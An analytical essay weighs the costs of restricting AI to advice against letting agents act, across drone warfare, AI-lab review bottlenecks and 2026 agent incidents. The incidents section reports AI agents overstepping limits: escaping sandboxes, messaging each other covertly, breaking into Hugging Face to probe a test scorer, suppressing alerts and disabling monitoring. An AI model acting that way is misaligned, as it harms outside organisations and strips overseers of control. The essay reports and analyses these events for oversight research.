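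Ukraine badly needs that saving in personnel. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week as the Russian drone unit Rubicon hunted them. Front-line units typically have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants fully autonomous drones.

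Danger to crews is mainly a reason to control machines remotely, which doesn't require an AI agent. Late in 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safer places. But remote control needs a working link, and one person can closely direct only a few machines. Some drones avoid jamming by unwinding a fibre-optic cable as they fly, so a person can steer them until impact. The cable limits range, adds weight and doesn't ease the shortage of operators.

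Reaction time matters more in defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor finds and destroys attacking drones without a person approving each interception. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, requiring approval in a mass attack could cause more casualties than letting the interceptor act under human supervision. Much of the difficulty is how few interceptions a person can approve in the time available. If 60 drones arrive within ten minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, one person can approve only 20. Three people could handle all 60 if the drones arrived at an even pace, which they seldom do.

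Full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and use software to make the final approach, avoid collisions or navigate despite jamming.

### The case for human judgment on the ground

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes a strong case against letting machines decide whom to kill in close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. But a city street is full of civilians, wreckage and enemies who try to look harmless. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge the difference from behaviour and context, and Ramos argues that more data will not give a machine that understanding.

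Ramos's own example is less favourable to human judgment. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to fire on an enemy position that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person who can take responsibility for it.

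This is a good argument for an adviser, though it doesn't prove that a machine could never decide better. The Patriot figures support him on the narrower point that, when nearly everyone in view is a friend or a civilian, even a low error rate can mean that many of the people hit are the wrong ones. An enemy can also learn how the software identifies targets and imitate a civilian, so good test results are less reassuring.

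### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. According to an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and the important human judgment is the decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed.

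The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This group includes homing missiles and would include a drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can override it. Octopus fits that description, as does Patriot in automatic mode.

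The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. CSIS wants the revision to treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the rules closer to practice, since software that finds and ranks targets can shape a strike without firing anything.

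The military's targeting doctrine has already moved further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says a revision approved in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones.

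Congress could turn part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing, reported on 17 November that staff were still negotiating a compromise with the House. If the requirement passes, the Pentagon would still have to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

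The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Oversight has fewer resources. Congress's auditors questioned officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment (KJZZ, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

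### Which engagements an advice-only force would lose

When an advice-only force faces a rival that lets AI agents fire and manoeuvre, its prospects depend on whether people can describe the right response before the fight starts.

| Engagement | A person approves each action | Pre-set rules |
|---|---|---|
| Several fast missiles approaching a ship | Too slow | Work well if few friendly aircraft are near |
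| Ballistic missile attack | Often too slow | Work, but false tracks can be deadly |
| Gun fight between jets | Loses | Too rigid against a manoeuvring opponent |
| Long-range air combat | Usually fast enough to fire | Can help with evasion |
| Attack drones under jamming | Loses many drones unless they use cable | Can hold course or home on a chosen target |
| Mass drone attack | Too few people to approve shots | Work in airspace closed to friendly aircraft |
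| Fighting among civilians | Often slow, but the safer choice | Poor, because context matters too much |

An advice-only force would be at its clearest disadvantage in a close-range gun fight. Its pilots could still win through skill, but an AI adviser would help them little. The force would do better to fire from long range and avoid close fights, as modern air forces already try to do.

Jammed attack drones are a borderline case between AI advice and autonomous agents. If an AI model steers the drone for the last 300 metres, the model is an agent for those 11 seconds, even though a person chose the target. Simpler homing software can follow a heat source or a patch of contrast, but it may lose the target against a cluttered background. A force that used no AI guidance would need more drones and operators for each hit, or would have to control its drones by cable.

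Pre-set rules are also predictable. An attacker who knows which speed and height trigger a ship's missiles can send cheap decoys that match, drawing fire from interceptors that may cost millions of dollars each. An agent might recognise the decoys sooner, though attackers can fool AI models too. The advice-only force can have an AI adviser study each raid and propose a better rule for people to approve before the next raid. This works if raids are hours apart, but it can't help against a new kind of decoy in the middle of an attack.

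## Software and AI research at the laboratories

In software and AI research, the advice-only actor's main problem is how much work it can get done, not how fast it can respond. A programmer seldom loses anything by waiting five minutes for someone to approve a change, whereas a ship's crew may have only a minute to stop a missile. But the leading laboratories run so many agents at once that these short waits add up to the working time of thousands of people.

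A strictly advice-only laboratory would have a person approve every change to shared code, every experiment on the company's computers and every expense. In a looser arrangement, the AI writes and tests a change by itself, and a person approves it before it goes into the shared code. The AI then acts as an agent while it works on the change and as an adviser when it submits the change for approval.

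### How many reviewers 30,000 agents need

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If each agent needed one five-minute approval an hour, the laboratory would need 2,500 people reviewing at all times. With 40-hour working weeks, that would take about 10,500 reviewers and cost about $2.2 billion a year at an assumed $100 an hour. A rich laboratory might be able to afford this, but it would struggle to find that many people who understand the work.

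The number depends on how often the agents stop:

| Each agent needs a five-minute approval every | People reviewing at any moment |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15,000 |
| 1 hour | 2,500 |
| 8 hours | 313 |
| 24 hours | 104 |

A laboratory with only 500 reviewers on duty could give 6,000 approvals an hour. If each agent needs one approval an hour, that is enough for 6,000 agents, and running the other 24,000 would add nothing. Agents that can work longer between approvals help, but only if the reviews don't get longer too. If every hour of an agent's work takes five minutes to check, the laboratory needs 2,500 reviewers for all 30,000 agents, however it spaces the reviews.

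Approving each separate action would take even more people. Anthropic counted over a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. At ten seconds each, approving them would have occupied about 3,700 people working around the clock all month. Anthropic instead uses an automatic monitor to check every action, usually within seconds. It blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

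The monitor blocked about 21,000 actions that month. Ten full-time employees could spend five minutes reviewing each blocked action, but only if nobody reviewed the other 99.998% of actions. The published figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

### The laboratories' own measures

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a six-level index devised by the research group Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so AL3 alone accounted for over 64%.

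Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy rated how automated they were. Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to rate AI's work is a risk and that the industry has no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

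The company also had reasons to want a high figure. It sells Claude and was preparing to offer shares to the public, and its chief executive was calling for a coordinated slowdown, which rapid automation would make more urgent. The rise is probably real, because a constant bias in the ratings would affect both dates. But a quarter of the tasks may contribute much more or less than a quarter of the progress.

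OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a human had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI, which sells the agents it was rating, used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and left out the unclear cases.

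By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures the work staff hand to agents, not the number of researchers agents could replace. An agent may spend hours on failed attempts, or on work nobody would have paid a person to do.

### Rivals with agents also wait for people

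The interventions at OpenAI show that laboratories using agents can also spend time waiting for people, as an advice-only laboratory would. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found in an October study of its own staff that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would leave the other 20%, so a session would be at most about five times as fast.

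Employees can recover much of this loss by running several sessions at once. Five sessions that each work 20% of the time do as much as one that never stops. Each task still takes longer, but total output doesn't have to fall. Parallel sessions are less useful when every experiment depends on the result of the one before it.

The 80% figure may also overstate the harm. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. If the two figures describe the same sessions, each hour of human work corresponded to about 30 hours of open sessions. Many of those sessions were probably idle overnight or had finished their work before anyone closed them.

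Checking the results is harder to do in parallel. The Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) says that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic had already described human code review as its constraint in June and called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. A laboratory that made its staff read every line would lose much of what it had gained from using agents.

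### How one software company kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on review, because the mid-sized software firm it studied took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code. The researchers followed 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

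The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company kept up mostly by letting software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
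| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares give a rough idea of how much stricter review would have reduced output. The number of pull requests with written human comments rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. If reviewers had no time for more, and the company had still required comments on 39% of pull requests, total volume could have risen only to 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1. The company would then have finished about 54% as many pull requests as it did. Keeping the old 89% share for any human review, including approvals without comment, would have allowed about 76% as many. The study doesn't establish that reviewers were working at their limit, so the true loss might be smaller.

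The missing reviews did no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain. If human review was catching few serious errors, it would have reduced an advice-only company's output with little gain in quality.

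The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that coding activity had risen far more than software releases. A competitor that loses half of its pull requests may therefore lose much less than half of its new products.

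Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of the difference is due to the people and not their tools. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people and found that 77.8% said more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common.

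### How much faster AI research has become

If AI has hardly accelerated research, a laboratory can't lose much by using it only for advice. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a low-confidence estimate that AI made research labour about 1.55 times as fast. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that researchers' output had more than doubled. He applied standard economic assumptions to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

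Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and criticised its sample size, its wording and the lack of detail in its questions.

Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress in September. METR published a newer estimate in November, after working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. It put Anthropic's pace of improvement at 1.9 times its pace before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The interval includes values below and above two, so the estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. METR used an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the general improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to rely on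 METR's judgement.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone makes research at Anthropic about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, and a laboratory without help from AI would need about 20 months to do what Anthropic does in 12. An advice-only laboratory should lose less time, because advice helps too. Globaia, which summarised the findings in English, says that the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But this help includes agents that write and run code, and nobody has measured how much of the acceleration would remain if a person approved every step.

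### When a small delay compounds

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In a simplified form, their condition is

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how strongly algorithms improve in response to research effort, *u* is how much that effort increases as AI improves, and *c* is how much the AI's capabilities increase as algorithms improve. Capabilities are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

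In the past, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The index rises by about 7 points when efficiency triples, which makes *c* about 6.5. The condition then holds if *u* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must add about 15% to research productivity. At that rate, 7 points would roughly triple research effort, the increase that was needed to triple efficiency.

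To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a model from early 2025 that scored 16 points lower. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over that range, the gain would be only 9% a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Redwood Research's estimate of a 1.55-fold increase would give less than 3% a point. Productivity would have to rise about ninefold to reach 15%. The economists therefore doubt that progress is self-sustaining now, but they think the value is rising and don't rule out a change in the near future.

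Limited computing power may reduce the advantage of using autonomous agents for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If an experiment occupies the available chips for three days, a five-minute approval adds about 0.1% to its duration, and a person can approve the next experiment while the current one is running. An advice-only laboratory with the same chips would then run almost as many experiments as its rival.

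An advice-only laboratory would also need to choose experiments as well as its rivals do. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. If that result holds in ordinary work, people who overrule the AI without a specific reason will often waste computing power.

The delay matters much more if the gains compound. Suppose a laboratory with agents takes 12 months to build each generation of models, and its advice-only rival takes 13 because of approvals. After ten years, the first laboratory has finished ten generations and its rival nine. Now suppose that at both laboratories the rest of the work takes 20% less time with each generation, while approvals still take the rival a month. The first laboratory finishes its tenth generation after about four and a half years,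 when its rival has finished only six.

Approvals take a total of ten months over the ten generations in both examples. But in the second example, the faster laboratory completes the tenth generation in only 1.6 months, so a month of approvals makes the advice-only laboratory take over 60% longer, compared with 8% longer for the first generation. To stay close, the advice-only laboratory would have to speed up its approvals as quickly as the rest of its work, for instance by approving a series of experiments and a spending limit in advance. It would also benefit if its rival had to pause some of its training, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

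## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 cost the companies that ran them

A laboratory that lets agents act without approval may have to stop them after an accident, which gives slower rivals time to catch up. OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026, for 25 days in total, after its agents escaped from their testing or training environments. But other organisations bore much of the harm, and OpenAI's closest competitors had similar accidents.

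### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes (isolated computers that should have had no internet access), without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to send one another messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

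About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had found a shortcut to the answers, but their transcripts show that they wrongly assumed the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

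OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report marks it. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI staff saw an agent get forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed warnings. The alarm that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

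OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, and used it during much of its training but not during these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Like Knight Capital, OpenAI had skipped a precaution that would not have required a person to approve each action.

### Other incidents and late disclosure

In September, OpenAI published its first cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents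 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI also told California's attorney general that, by its own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

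The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes from sandboxes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often took weeks or months to disclose incidents, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them. Customers can't respond to an accident they haven't heard about, so these delays protect a fast company from its competitors.

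### How much time OpenAI lost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

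| Measure | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research, smaller training runs, products |
| Hold on the largest planned run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs |
| Pause in training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, ending 1 October | Security tests, including some by agents |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor released on 17 November | Work on the successor |

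Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. If the largest training run would otherwise have started that day, the shutdown delayed it by 39 days. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI has not said when it had planned to start the run.

The 25 days of pauses are about 7% of a year. In the earlier example of two laboratories, approvals delayed the advice-only laboratory by a month for each twelve-month generation of models. Stopping all work for 25 days would cancel most of that disadvantage, but these pauses did not stop all work. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* denied that the first pause applied to all research, training or products. If half of the work continued, the pauses lost about 12 days' work.

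Some of this delay would probably have happened without the intrusion. In August OpenAI said it was also slowing down because its next model, Astra, might be capable of dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's policy required it to pause development once a model reached that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

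The cancelled release is also weak evidence of what companies lose from accidents. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) covered the decision in late September. OpenAI's stated reason was that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, which is a fault in the model and not the result of a particular accident. The summer's incidents may still have made OpenAI less willing to release a model with that fault.

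### What the new safeguards cost

Monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips that had to monitor everything would therefore spend about 17% of its computing on monitoring. If its progress depended entirely on computing, it would lose the equivalent of 61 days a year. OpenAI should lose less because it doesn't monitor all of its computing this way.

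That is probably still cheaper than human approval. Monitoring software needs more chips, but a rich company can buy chips more easily than it can find thousands of qualified reviewers.

However, the software is not fully dependable. OpenAI reported in early October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR and Redwood Research later described a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses the two groups found in its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

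OpenAI still relies on people to stop agents in serious cases. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Because an agent could do a great deal in that hour, OpenAI wants software to shut down the most serious cases by itself. This would be a pre-set rule if people fix the conditions beforehand. OpenAI's accidents have led it to automate more of the stopping, and it shows no sign of returning to approving every action.

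The investigation itself was cheap for a company of this size. Outside experts put the computing cost at $4 million to $15 million, Fortune reported. Staff time probably cost more. In August about a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems moved to security work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The article is a Romanian summary of Reuters reporting that relies on one unnamed source for this figure.

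### Investigations and lawsuits

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

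On 16 November California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' attacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He also says Hugging Face was the first to alert OpenAI that it had lost control, whereas OpenAI says its own alarm did. No court has ruled on the case. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

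California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the penalties would total $400,000. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026), a Czech report on the complaint, reports about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. Counting each action as a violation would bring the total to about $88 million, or 0.007% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was seeking to raise money in November. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to test its models safely, and either demand could cost far more than the penalties.

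Other states may follow, since several attorneys general have said they are investigating. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, says Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that entered banks' networks. That claim needs confirmation from a source closer to the case.

### What the incidents did not stop

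OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the intrusion. It says the July events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. On 17 November, the day after California sued, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If OpenAI would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 in October, its customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update.

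OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027, but Bloomberg gives no reason, so the delay should not be attributed to the incidents. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors may have committed much of that before July, so the total is weak evidence of how they reacted to the incidents.

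It is unclear whether any slower developer gained customers or trust. Anthropic was the obvious alternative for businesses that wanted to leave OpenAI, but it had disclosed escapes of its own. A business that switched would have moved from one heavy user of agents to another, much as Knight's customers moved to other automated market makers. Every rival gained some time while OpenAI's training was on hold, but those that used agents could get more done in that time than an advice-only laboratory could.

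### A disaster that hits everyone

The rest of the industry could carry on after these accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the opposite case, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and the others could not carry on after a disaster. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

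If there is a disaster, every team gets 0, including the careful ones. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing to another.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead in capability by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team can win by going just below *s* − Δ. Its expected gain from winning is then almost *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It therefore has a reason to overtake whenever

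*s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader can be no safer than this without losing the race. The table shows the resulting probability of disaster.

| Leader's advantage Δ | When *e* is 1 | When *e* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A careful team in this model gains nothing by waiting for a reckless one to fail, because a disaster leaves both teams with 0. If two equally capable teams have an *e* of 0.5 and safety levels of 0.9 and 0.3, the reckless team wins the race. It then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of avoiding one, in which case the careful team gets the loser's 0.5. The careful team's expected result is therefore 0.15. By cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, it would win the race and get almost 0.3, although both teams would do better if both chose 0.9.

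The result changes in a variation not in the paper, where an accident eliminates only the team that causes it. Suppose the careful team can build its own AI after the reckless one fails, still with a safety level of 0.9. Its expected result rises from 0.15 to 0.78, because it gains an added 70% chance of getting a turn, which succeeds 90% of the time. Cutting safety to just under 0.3 would still give it only about 0.3, because its own accident would eliminate it, so it should now stay careful.

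More knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an *e* of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster in the model is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The average chance rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that can see they are close cut safety further. AI laboratories publish many of their test scores, which probably puts them closer to the second case.

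The model includes only one race and one possible disaster, so it poorly describes dozens of smaller incidents over several months. It fits the "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that current and former OpenAI employees, quoted in Bonta's complaint, warned about. An advice-only laboratory would have no market left to win after such an accident.

### When a rival's accidents help

A slower company gains most when the faster company bears the losses from its own accidents. Knight bore nearly all of the losses from its accident, but Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the damage from OpenAI's tests, the same length as OpenAI's first training pause. A slower competitor could just as easily have been the victim and lost time. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' unsafe experiments. If he wins, OpenAI will bear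 more of the cost.

Accidents must also be frequent enough to make up for the slower company's everyday delay. Let *n* be the number of accidents per generation of models, *d* the length of the stop after each one, *f* the share of work that stops, and *A* the time that the slower laboratory spends on approvals. The slower laboratory catches up when

*n* × *d* × *f* > *A*.

If approvals take 30 days per generation, it needs this many accidents:

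| What each accident stops | Accidents needed per generation |
|---|---|
| All work for 14 days | 3 |
| Half of the work for 14 days | 5 |
| A tenth of the work for 14 days | 22 |

OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control but announced only two training pauses in 2026, so most of the incidents evidently delayed it little. If a slower company also lacks reviewers, incidents would have to delay its rival even longer for the slower company to keep up. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, keeping the old rate of human review might have cut output to 76% of what it was. A rival without that limit would have to stop work for about 88 days a year to fall to the same level.

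To profit from a rival's accident, the slower company has to still be in business when it happens and have something to sell. Jefferies and Blackstone could profit from Knight Capital's failure because they had money ready that weekend. An advice-only laboratory might need to survive for several years with weaker models and fewer customers, and its investors may not wait that long.

Even then, it gains customers only if they see a difference between companies. If they accept Pusateri's argument that every major laboratory has this problem, they have little reason to leave OpenAI for another. An advice-only laboratory could point out that its AI takes no actions without approval, but customers who want agents would have to settle for advice. Regulators' response may be easier to predict. Some American legislators have proposed mandatory independent security audits for developers of the most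 powerful models. An advice-only laboratory would have to pay for audits too, though it should have fewer autonomous systems to inspect and fewer faults to fix.

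## Speed bumps, batch auctions and trading halts

A rule can slow every competitor at once, whereas an accident usually slows only the company that has it. Stock exchanges have the most experience with such rules. Some rules delay orders by less than a thousandth of a second, while others stop trading for 15 minutes. Advice-only users need the longer kind to approve a trade in time.

### The 350-microsecond delay

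A *speed bump* is a short delay that an exchange imposes on orders. IEX, an American exchange, sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. It delays outgoing messages, such as trade confirmations, by the same amount, according to the National Law Review.

IEX's 350-microsecond delay would achieve nothing by itself, because it applies to everyone equally. Suppose a price jumps on another exchange. Without the delay, a fast firm's order to buy at IEX's old price would arrive 200 microseconds later, and the market maker's cancellation would arrive after 210. With the delay, they arrive after 550 and 560 microseconds, so the fast firm still buys at the old price.

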